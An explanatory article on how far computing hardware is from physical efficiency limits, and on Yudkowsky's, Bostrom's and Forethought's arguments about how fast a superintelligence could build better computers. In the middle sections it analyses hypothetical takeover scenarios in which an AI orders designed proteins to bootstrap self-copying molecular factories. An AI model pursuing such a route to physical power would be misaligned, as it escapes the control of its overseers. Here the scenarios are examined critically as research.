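# Claims that superintelligent AI would quickly build far more efficient computers

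## How much energy computing needs and where the physical limits lie

Some people argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would soon design and build computers, perhaps out of single molecules, that do vastly more computation per unit of energy than silicon chips. If they are right, the efficiency limits of present hardware would hold AI back only briefly.

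The potential for improvement depends on how far today's chips are from the limits set by physics. Engineers usually measure efficiency in FLOP per joule, the number of floating-point operations (roughly, additions and multiplications) performed per joule of energy. Leading AI chips reach roughly 10^12 to 10^13. Estimates of the maximum range from a few hundred times that to several million times, mostly because they assume different kinds of computer.

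### Energy, heat and wires

A chip turns practically all the electricity it draws into heat, so its operator must both supply power and remove heat. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) calculates computing speed as the available power, times the share of it that goes to computing, times FLOP per joule. Where a grid connection fixes the power, most further improvement has to come from efficiency. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, fits about 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin GPUs (processors that began as graphics chips and now do most AI work) into a 100-megawatt site. Each generation of GPU also draws more power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts a single Rubin GPU at 2.3 kilowatts, up from the 1.8 that NVIDIA first announced.

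Nearly all of these chips use CMOS, the standard silicon transistor technology. Every wire and every transistor's control gate in a CMOS circuit acts as a small capacitor. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V draws CV² of energy from the supply. Half of that becomes heat during charging, and the other half stays in the capacitor until the circuit switches back and discharges it to ground, when it also becomes heat. Each change of state therefore dissipates ½CV², and a full cycle dissipates CV².

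Switching energy grows with the square of voltage, so for decades lowering the voltage was the best way to save energy. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026), voltage has effectively stopped falling, though capacitance still falls as transistors shrink. The paper's simulations put the gate capacitance of a modern transistor at about 64 attofarads, which at roughly 0.7 volts works out to 30–50 attojoules per full switching cycle (an attojoule is 10^-18 J). A complete digital multiply-and-add takes thousands of these cycles, plus the wiring between transistors, and uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 J) in logic alone.

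Wires have not had the same gains. Their capacitance depends mainly on their length, at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found that figure unchanged in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. As a result, moving a number often takes more energy than computing with it. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, collected published measurements for the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre processes. Between the two, the energy for a 32-bit operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, while the energy to fetch 64 bits from ordinary external memory stayed at about 1,300. They put the ratio near 1,000, but a 64-bit fetch delivers two 32-bit operands, so the ratio per operand is closer to 500. High-bandwidth memory, which is stacked close to the processor, reduces the energy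 for the same fetch to 250–450 picojoules.

Chip designers limit the energy spent moving data by reusing each number many times once it has arrived. *RPU* (2026) gives 3.44 picojoules per bit for a recent high-bandwidth memory, so fetching a 16-bit model weight takes about 55 picojoules, compared with roughly 0.6 for one 16-bit operation on a Rubin GPU at peak. If the chip performs some 300 operations per byte fetched, the ratio that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses as its reference line for datacenter chips, fetching adds less than 0.1 picojoule per operation. But when a language model writes text for a single user, each weight is used for only one multiplication and one addition before the chip must fetch it again for the next word. Moving data then takes nearly all the energy, so better transistors alone would change little.

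### The Landauer limit

Below all of this lies a limit that does not depend on transistors. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that destroying information must release heat. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Two equally likely states correspond to an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T that means heat of at least

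kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 J

at 300 kelvins, about room temperature. One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Colder hardware lowers the figure in proportion, but a refrigerator that pumps the heat back out to a room at 300 K must spend at least the difference, so the total bill stays the same.

D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, use a more general form of the limit, in which the minimum energy of a computation is kT ln 2 times the number of bits of information lost between input and output. For example, an AND gate with two random input bits takes in two bits of information. Its output is 1 only a quarter of the time and carries about 0.81 bits, so the gate loses about 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 J. A NOT gate loses no information, since its output reveals its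 input, so the limit sets no minimum energy for it.

Laboratory experiments have supported Landauer's principle. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) used a microscopic particle in a trap with two wells as a one-bit memory and measured the heat released as they erased the bit. When the erasure was slow, the mean heat settled at the Landauer limit. Faster erasure releases more heat, and any erasure in finite time exceeds the limit, because reaching it exactly requires the system to stay in equilibrium throughout (*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, 2026).

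The limit sets a minimum energy only for operations that lose information. A computation can in principle avoid it by using steps that each preserve enough information to be undone. *Approaching Landauer's Bound In A Spin-Encoded Quantum Computer* (2023) describes an experiment in which reversible operations dissipated much less than kT ln 2, while irreversible ones dissipated much more. Machines that don't use digital gates can avoid the limit in a different way. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) derives that sufficiently slow inference needs no minimum work in one class of physical neural network, which computes by letting a physical system settle into equilibrium.

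### Why reliable switching costs far more

No practical switch runs near the limit, mainly because of thermal noise. The chance that a random thermal jolt carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is about e^(-E/kT). To keep the error probability down to p, a simple switch has to dissipate about kT ln(1/p), according to *Power dissipation in spintronic devices*. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) finds roughly twice that for a magnetic switch.

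In a real chip, p must be very small. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI accelerator of 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 2 × 10^27 switches in five years. Keeping the expected number of thermal errors over that time to one or fewer requires a barrier of about 63 kT for each switch, which is about ninety times the Landauer limit. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for deterministic logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules. Today's transistors use 30–50 attojoules, about a hundred times that minimum.

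This limit is less strict than Landauer's. A switch with a high barrier could in theory dissipate only kT ln 2 per erasure if the barrier rose and fell in an elaborate, precisely timed sequence. Neural networks also tolerate a fair number of wrong bits, so their hardware could run with a smaller margin against errors. Both approaches could make computers more efficient, but neither comes from shrinking an ordinary transistor.

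### How much room CMOS has left

Ho and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI and MIT FutureTech, asked how efficient a conventional chip could ever become. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires, and chose 4-bit arithmetic because low precision uses less energy and is often enough for neural networks.

The estimate for transistors multiplies the energy per switch, 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J, by the number of switches per operation, taken to be 30 to 3,000. The low end is based on an actual circuit design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch in a given step. The high end allows for control logic and other overhead, which is large in real chips. By the same estimate, the H100 uses around ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would.

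To estimate the energy used by the wires, they assumed one charged wire per switch and multiplied capacitance per unit length, wire length and voltage squared. Their ranges allow for large improvements. At the optimistic end, capacitance per unit length falls to a tenth of today's value, the average wire shrinks to 12.5 nanometres from the roughly 240 they infer for the H100, and the supply voltage drops to 0.1 volts. Leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off, was too small to matter in most cases.

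Random sampling from all these ranges gave them a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. Their baseline, the H100, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule. To compare the two, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of its precision, so a 16-bit operation uses sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that assumption, the ceiling is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

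The inputs are educated guesses, and the paper has some minor inconsistencies. For instance, its printed range for wire losses matches a calculation with the voltage unsquared, although its formula squares it. The estimate is good to an order of magnitude, which is all it was meant to be. It covers only digital, irreversible machines that keep memory separate from logic and use no engineered nanomaterials, which excludes nearly everything that advocates of a hardware leap propose.

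Chips since the H100 have achieved little of the 200-fold improvement. NVIDIA lists 4 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second for a Rubin GPU, where "dense" means without credit for skipping zeros. At the reported 2.3 kilowatts, that is 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, only 1.2 times the H100's efficiency, which leaves a factor of about 170 still to gain. Designers have put most of their effort into lower precision instead. At 8 bits, Rubin reaches 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, compared with about 2.8 × 10^12 for the H100. The H100 figure is its dense rate, half the headline figure quoted in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026). The 8-bit gain is 2.7-fold over the roughly four years between the two chips, or about 28% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a faster long-run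 trend of 40% a year, but even at that rate a 200-fold improvement takes about sixteen years.

The remaining room looks larger at 4 bits than at 16, because real chips save less energy from low precision than the square law implies. Rubin becomes about nine times more efficient going from 16 to 4 bits, rather than sixteen times. At 4 bits it delivers 1.5 × 10^13 dense FLOP per joule, about 310 times below the ceiling. Microsoft's Maia 200, an inference chip that performs over 10^16 4-bit operations per second at 750 watts, delivers 1.3 × 10^13, about 350 times below. These differences are all smaller than the uncertainty in the ceiling. The ceiling of Ho and colleagues corresponds to about 0.2 femtojoules per operation at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16. Katti and colleagues cite them for a much higher CMOS floor of about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 J) per operation, which they write that the best systems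 are approaching, but the Maia 200 already uses only 75 per 4-bit operation.

### From erasures to operations

Estimating how efficient computers could become beyond CMOS requires converting the Landauer limit into FLOP per joule, which depends on a guess at how many bits an operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate about 10 bits for an 8-bit operation in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough note. They reason that the operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits, and that intermediate steps lose a few more. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the ceiling is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They put the chips of early 2025 at about 10^13, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for improvement.

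The same calculation applies to a 2026 machine. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* has eight Rubin GPUs and draws about 24 kilowatts, including its other processors and network links. It performs 1.4 × 10^17 dense 8-bit operations per second, or 5.8 × 10^12 per joule. The table below repeats the calculation at three precisions, scaling the erasures with the number of bits, and then at 8 bits with more erasures.

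| Precision | Erasures per operation | DGX Rubin NVL8, FLOP per joule | Landauer ceiling, FLOP per joule | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 7.1 |
| 8-bit | 10 | 5.8 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 6.8 |
| 4-bit | 5 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 7.0 × 10^19 | 6.8 |
| 8-bit | 100 | 5.8 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 5.8 |
| 8-bit | 1,000 | 5.8 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 4.8 |

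The gap is slightly wider than Davidson and colleagues estimated, mostly because 10^13 was a round number and the 2026 figure counts a whole system at dense rates. Numerical precision hardly affects the gap, since changing it shifts chip efficiency and the physical limit together. The gap depends heavily on the number of erasures assumed, and the estimate of ten could be too high or too low.

Ten erased bits per operation is a low figure for any machine that resembles a present computer. Such a machine builds a multiplication out of many small gates, most of which discard information. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) counts about 1,000 gates in a 32-bit multiplication, which sets a minimum of 3 attojoules, or about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. But ten is too high as a strict minimum. A step that multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running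 total and keeps both inputs loses only what it rounds off, because subtracting the product would recover the earlier total. The same paper makes this point, but adds that realistic computers use gates that erase information. The 6.5 orders of magnitude therefore apply to an imagined machine that is irreversible but wastes almost nothing in its intermediate steps.

These figures are also all peak rates. Sharma uses 10^12 FLOP per joule as a fair value for real workloads in 2026, after accounting for memory traffic, cooling and idle time. The room for improvement looks several times larger when measured from that value, but some of the difference comes from inefficiency in how people run the machines, which a new kind of device would not remove by itself.

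Three factors explain most of the gap between the Landauer ceiling and the CMOS ceiling. With 4-bit operations, five erasures per operation and kT ln 2 per erasure, the limit is 7 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Using 100 kT per erasure for reliability lowers it to about 5 × 10^17. Raising the number of switches per operation from five to 300, the middle of the range that Ho and colleagues use, lowers it to 8 × 10^15. Energy used in the wires lowers it further, to roughly 5 × 10^15. A molecular computer that still erased bits would have to reduce these same three energy demands, and smaller parts directly help only with the wires.

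Reversible logic is the exception because its steps lose no information and its friction-like losses shrink as it runs more slowly. The table below compares the limits at 8-bit precision, using Ho and colleagues' own square law to convert their estimate.

| Kind of machine | 8-bit FLOP per joule | Room above a Rubin GPU | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chips | about 8 × 10^12 | none | Rubin at its dense peak, 2.3 kW per GPU |
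| Best CMOS | about 1.2 × 10^15 | about 150-fold (30 to 800) | Digital and irreversible, memory separate from logic |
| Landauer-limited logic | 3.5 × 10^17 to 3.5 × 10^19 | about 50,000-fold to 5 million-fold | 1,000 to 10 erasures per operation at 300 K, with nothing added for speed, reliability or wires |
| Reversible logic | no fixed ceiling | no fixed limit | No energy floor for steps that lose no information; any bits the machine does erase still cost kT ln 2 each |

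## The view that superintelligence would reach molecular computers within days or months

The largest gains in these estimates require machines that nobody has built. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the main proponent of the view that a superintelligence would build them very quickly. The fastest version of the claim combines two passages from a book chapter he published in 2008. In one, a fast-thinking AI acquires molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) about a week after it works out how proteins fold. In the other, very powerful "nanocomputers" are among the first and easiest things to make with that machinery. Together, the passages imply that a superintelligence would have molecular computers within days or months of its arrival.

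### Machines that design machines

The underlying idea appears earlier in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where the British statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

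His argument covers hardware as well as software, since people design both circuits and programs. But it concerns only design and gives no timescale. Each new machine still has to be built, and most of the later disagreement is about how long that takes.

Yudkowsky's early version did have a timescale, which came from hardware. In 1996 he asked what would happen to the eighteen-month doubling of computing power once computers were doing the research. He returned to the question in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). By then he found his old formulation "horrifyingly naive", but it is still the simplest way to see how better hardware could speed up its own improvement.

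Suppose that each doubling takes eighteen months of thinking, and that the thinkers are programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The programs then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. The total approaches 36 months, however many doublings there are. In continuous form, let s be the programs' speed relative to human researchers. With human researchers, speed grows at a constant rate r, so ds/dt = rs, and the growth is exponential. Programs running at speed s do s years of research per calendar year, which adds another factor of s:

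ds/dt = rs², with the solution s = 1/(1 − rt).

If r matches an eighteen-month doubling, s becomes infinite after 26 months. Yudkowsky used an equivalent model in the 2008 debate and added that it holds only as long as Moore's law would otherwise have continued. That may not be long for energy efficiency, because the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips is fewer than eight doublings above a Rubin GPU. Beyond that ceiling, the programs would need a different kind of computer.

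The timeline depends heavily on the starting speed. Programs that began at a thousand times human speed would finish the whole series of doublings in about 26 hours. But the model includes only the time spent thinking. If making and testing the chips for each doubling also took three months, there could be at most four doublings a year, however fast the designers thought. To get molecular computers in days, the AI would need to manufacture hardware almost as quickly as it could design it.

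### Fast thought and fast tools

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky argued that physics would allow a brain that runs a million times faster than a human one at the same size and temperature, without reversible computing. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each synaptic operation dissipates about 15,000 attojoules, while the Landauer limit for erasing one bit is 0.003 attojoules. A mind running a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and more than 19,000 years in a week.

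This argument has less energy to spare than it seems to. A millionfold speed-up at constant power leaves 0.015 attojoules per synaptic operation, only five times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A conventional switch reliable enough for a large machine needs about 0.4 attojoules. If imitating one synaptic operation took 300 such switches, the fast mind would draw about 8,000 times as much power as a brain, or roughly 160 kilowatts, not counting the wires. A datacenter could easily supply that, so the energy requirement doesn't rule out the speed-up, but such a mind would do less per joule than the comparison with the Landauer limit suggests.

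Ordinary laboratory work would be extremely slow for a mind that fast, so Yudkowsky expected it to look for tools that work at the speed of molecules, whose basic interactions take femtoseconds to picoseconds. He cited designs by K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did the main theoretical work on molecular manufacturing, for molecular manipulators that would perform over a million operations per second. Yudkowsky called such tools "rapid infrastructure". He included molecular nanotechnology because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts from which the machinery could copy itself.

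The first step would use proteins, chain molecules that fold into definite shapes and that living cells already use as machine parts. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI designs proteins by calculation and orders them from commercial laboratories, some of which already advertised a 72-hour turnaround when he wrote. The proteins form a crude molecular system that can follow instructions. That system builds a better one, and so on up to full nanotechnology. He estimated that this would take about a week.

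Two 72-hour orders would take up most of a week. For the estimate to hold, proteins designed almost entirely by calculation would have to work on the first or second try, and every later stage would have to go even faster. Yudkowsky presented the route as something he had imagined. He wrote that he did not know the shortest path and that a mind with thousands of subjective years to think might find a better one.

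### Self-improvement and the supply chain

The 2008 debate with Hanson was mainly about where the fast-thinking AI would come from. Yudkowsky compared an AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor. The physicist Enrico Fermi's group needed years to build the first one, but once each neutron produced 1.0006 new neutrons on average, the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died away. Yudkowsky made the same point about bond interest in his essay "Recursive Self-Improvement". If an investor spends the interest, total earnings grow linearly (y = mt), but if the investor reinvests it, they grow exponentially (dy/dt = my).

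Yudkowsky expected an AI that rewrites its own methods of thought either to stall or to take off, because a steady climb at a human pace would require diminishing returns of just the right strength. His example of stalling was EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb. It made some useful changes to itself and then ran out of improvements. None of these equations refers to molecular computers. In "Hard Takeoff", the next essay in his series, he called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor".

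Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination" discusses hardware in more detail. A laboratory that finds a way to make chips 50% faster has to wait for someone to build a new factory. It also gets most of its technology from others. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and hoped to use better computer tools to build better ones. Yudkowsky calculated that if a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity becomes an overall gain of only 0.5%. A molecular factory that could make its own parts, solar cells and more factories would remove both limits.

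The same essay has the clearest example of faster hardware and faster thinking accelerating each other. Yudkowsky supposed that mature nanotechnology already exists and that researchers have copied human minds into nanocomputers, where they run at 10,000 times human speed. In one hour, they get about a year to work on their own hardware and software, and they reach 100,000 times human speed. In the next hour, they get more than ten years and reach a million times human speed. Yudkowsky said he didn't believe in this scenario and used it only to show how unstable a race between such groups would be. The scenario also assumes that the hardest step, developing nanotechnology, is already done.

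Hanson doubted that step. He argued that manufacturers often do not know how they achieve their quality, and that they depend on skilled workers whom they cannot yet replace. Most tools, he added, also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He also doubted that a few proteins ordered by mail would give an AI as much power as Yudkowsky supposed.

Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes, the parts of cells that make proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson replied that the story required extreme intelligence, because a week-old machine with no visible achievements would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

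Ribosomes prove that self-copying molecular machinery can exist. But they make soft molecules in water and need the rest of the cell to do it, whereas the proposed computers are mostly stiff, diamond-like structures. Yudkowsky himself had warned in "Total Nano Domination" against reading too much into biology. He wrote that evolution builds self-copying into all living things, so its being common does not mean it is easy.

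Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the argument in more general terms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improvement, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The runaway Moore's-law model is a special case in which effort rises with speed while recalcitrance falls in proportion to it. In practice, recalcitrance could just as well rise as the easy improvements run out, and the formula doesn't determine which will happen. Bostrom also described a "hardware overhang", in which plenty of computing power already exists when the right software is developed. An AI could then become much more capable on existing chips before anyone built better ones. For the physical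 steps, he quoted Yudkowsky's protein scenario, so his book adds little independent support for the one-week figure.

### The argument as a list of premises

None of these texts sets out the whole case for a rapid leap in computing hardware, but together they contain five premises:

1. Physics allows computers far better than today's.
2. The main obstacle to building them is knowing what to build.
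3. A fast enough thinker can work that out with few experiments.
4. Some quick route, such as ordering proteins, leads to the first molecular tools.
5. Tools that copy themselves then supply factories and computers in any quantity.

The first premise has the best support. The Landauer limit allows tens of thousands to millions of times the energy efficiency of a Rubin GPU. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky gives computers that perform 10^25 operations per second as an example of what people expect from a civilization centuries ahead, and what an AI might invent quickly. Rubin GPUs running at their 8-bit peak would need 1.3 terawatts to reach that speed, the output of about 1,300 large nuclear reactors. At the most generous estimate of the Landauer limit, 290 kilowatts would be enough. Drexler's mechanical computers are the best-known candidates for closing part of this gap.

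Yudkowsky argues that design is the bottleneck by comparing it to software. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet making the bits do what they want still takes enormous effort. He thought Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* was properly cautious except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken component fails visibly, at once and without side effects. But a design bottleneck supports a fast leap only if the AI is extraordinarily good at design. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave the difficulty of design and engineering as his main reason for thinking nanotechnology might arrive gradually.

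The timeline therefore depends heavily on how much an AI could work out without experiments. Yudkowsky returned to this question in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. He argued that minds much smarter than humans would learn from less evidence, and that in theory they could need very much less. One bit of information can rule out at most half of the probability spread over all hypotheses. A hundred well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one design from 10^30 equally likely ones, and a laboratory instrument can record far more than a hundred bits in a second.

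That limit, however, is for ideal reasoning and applies only to bits that are relevant to the question. Thousands of readings may reveal little about why a particular molecule sticks to its neighbour. Yudkowsky's other example, AlphaZero, surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go has exact rules, so AlphaZero could play millions of games inside a computer. Nobody can simulate a new molecular factory that accurately. *AGI Ruin* acknowledges that no developer could train an AI through a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, so the AI would have to acquire the skill from other tasks.

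Part of the protein step has become more plausible since 2008. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. Then AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, and Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he now hears the question less often. But in his 2008 scenario, the AI also had to write sequences whose folded forms would each do a chosen job in a complex chemical system. Knowing each protein's shape helps with that, but the proteins must also work together and then build something that isn't a protein.

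All five premises must be true for the leap to happen. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three. Yudkowsky himself warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, even as it makes it more convincing. He defends his argument by saying that proteins are only one route among many, and that an AI that found one route blocked would try another. This makes it more likely that some route exists, but it gives less support to the premise about experiments, because every route depends on getting unfamiliar chemistry right in very few attempts.

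### From a microgram to a kilogram

Self-copying is the easiest part of the argument to put into numbers. Drexler estimated in *Nanosystems* that a molecular manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 10^4 seconds, a little under three hours. Going from one microgram of machinery to one kilogram is a factor of 10^9, and since 2^30 is about 1.07 × 10^9, that takes 30 doublings:

30 × 10^4 s = 3 × 10^5 s ≈ 3.5 days

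Another 20 doublings would turn the kilogram into 1,000 tonnes. The table shows how the times change if copying is slower than Drexler thought.

| Doubling time | 1 microgram to 1 kilogram | 1 kilogram to 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 seconds | 3.5 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 day | 30 days | 20 days |
| 1 month | 2.5 years | 1 year 8 months |

The starting mass has little effect on the total time. Starting with a picogram, roughly the mass of a bacterium, adds 20 doublings and raises the first total to 5.8 days. The doubling time matters more, and Drexler's figure is a calculation, as nobody has built such a system. But with the original starting mass, a doubling time eight times as long as his would still give a kilogram in about 28 days.

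The calculation also assumes that the machinery copies all of itself and never runs short of energy or raw materials. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed systems that fall short of this, such as a factory that makes 99% of itself but has to buy one expensive computer chip. If the bought parts are 1% of its mass, every kilogram of new machinery requires ten grams of them, so growth stops compounding once the suppliers can't deliver any faster. Yudkowsky expected real projects to pass through stages like this, with several countries improving their partly self-copying machines in parallel.

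Once a complete self-copying factory exists, copying would produce large quantities within days or weeks at any doubling time close to Drexler's. If the first factory took ten years to develop, the 3.5 days of copying would add about a tenth of one percent to the total time. The dispute about speed is therefore almost entirely about how long the first factory would take to develop.

### Possible, discoverable and fast

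People who discuss this view often treat three claims as one: that far better substrates (the physical devices that carry out a computation) are possible, that an AI would discover how to make them, and that it would do so within days or months.

Physics determines whether better substrates are possible, and engineers can investigate the question now. The Landauer calculation answers only part of it, by showing that thermodynamics doesn't forbid a very efficient computer. It doesn't identify an arrangement of atoms that computes reliably, let alone one that somebody could assemble.

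Good's argument is mostly relevant to discovery. If such devices can exist and machines become better than people at research, it is reasonable to expect the machines to find them eventually. The claim would still be true if that took a century. The claim could also fail if the best devices were impossible to manufacture or barely better than good silicon.

Speed is the most demanding of the three, and Yudkowsky was more tentative about it. He stated that a millionfold-faster brain is physically possible, but said only that one could imagine the protein route taking a week. He was more confident that an AI's intelligence would jump sharply, which he thought was the most likely outcome. But such a jump would not determine how many rounds of chemistry the AI needed afterwards.

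Evidence for one claim often does little to support the others. The gap between a Rubin GPU and the Landauer limit could be a factor of a million whether closing it took a week or fifty years. AlphaFold 2 made the protein route more credible but did not show that it would lead to working molecular logic. A person can consistently accept that better computers are possible and that AI would find them, and still expect the work to take years.

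### How the emphasis has changed

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument relied on faster chips, but by 2008 he had moved the main feedback loop into software. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he called it "extremely questionable" that large computers are what makes AI possible, and he doubted that a thousand times more hardware would produce anything close to a thousand times more intelligence. In the debate, he guessed that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the time, perhaps even on one from 1996. He still considered molecular nanotechnology important, mostly as a fast way for an AI to act on the physical world, with better computers as one of its products.

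His 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treated hardware as one input among several. It examined what return an AI would get from reinvesting its mental work in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and left the size of that return as an open research question.

*AGI Ruin* uses nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky chose it because he thought the existing analysis was detailed enough to show that at least this much is physically attainable, and the example does not involve better computers. Better computers also play little part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, where the AI in the main scenario starts out on a large cluster of ordinary GPUs.

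## The view that AI would improve hardware quickly but over years

Another view is that AI would improve computers more slowly, through the companies that already make chips. AI systems would take over research at those companies and improve the chips, which would then run more and better AI researchers. Progress could become very fast, but each improvement would have to pass through laboratories and factories before it could help with the next. The fullest statement of this view is *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

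### Three feedback loops

The essay distinguishes three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems develop better training methods, data and programs. In the chip technology loop, the only one that improves the chips themselves, AI systems do the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories and mine the raw materials.

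All three loops have delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Bringing better chip technology into the factories takes months, and making enough of the new chips to be useful takes many more months. Building a new factory takes years.

The delays also vary a lot within chip technology. When NVIDIA finishes a new design, a factory can often start printing it immediately. When ASML improves its machines, somebody has to build and install the new ones before any chip benefits. Basic materials science can take much longer to reach a product. Forethought argues that the loop need not move at the pace of its slowest part, because design and ASML's research contribute more to progress than materials science does. That is reasonable for ordinary chips but less convincing for molecular computers, which would depend on new materials and new ways of making them from the start.

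Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and programs can test other programs quickly. Chip research would take longer to automate because much of the skill passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't build AI, and because many of the experiments are physical. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

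### The test for acceleration

A feedback loop may not speed up, because research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and this can cancel the benefit of having more researchers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, test for this with r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input (all the work done so far) doubles. For example, 200 people working for a year count as twice as much input as 100 people working for a year.

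Suppose that chip performance A grows as the cumulative research R raised to the power r. If AI does all the research, runs on the latest chips and has a fixed budget, the amount of research done per year is proportional to A. The growth rate of chip performance is then

(1/A) dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − 1/r).

If r is 1, the exponent is zero and growth stays at a constant percentage rate. If r is 3, each doubling of performance takes 63% as long as the one before, and if r is one half, each takes twice as long. Human population growth is a historical example of acceleration. By the paper's figures, the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

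For chips, the main evidence is that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has recently produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar, a 32-fold gain. The figure comes from an earlier report by Davidson on AI takeoff. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, that report's median estimate was 2.9 years for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

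Davidson and colleagues then adjust the figure of five. AI would supply thinking, but hardware research also needs laboratories, equipment and test chips. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, so doubling the thinking alone gives about three doublings, or an eightfold gain. They raise the three to about six because more computing power also lets developers train more capable models, which makes each AI researcher more productive. They then lower it to about four because ideas are getting harder to find. They allow for a further reduction, without giving a number, because many experts think that silicon is close to fundamental limits, and they conclude that r is still comfortably above 1.

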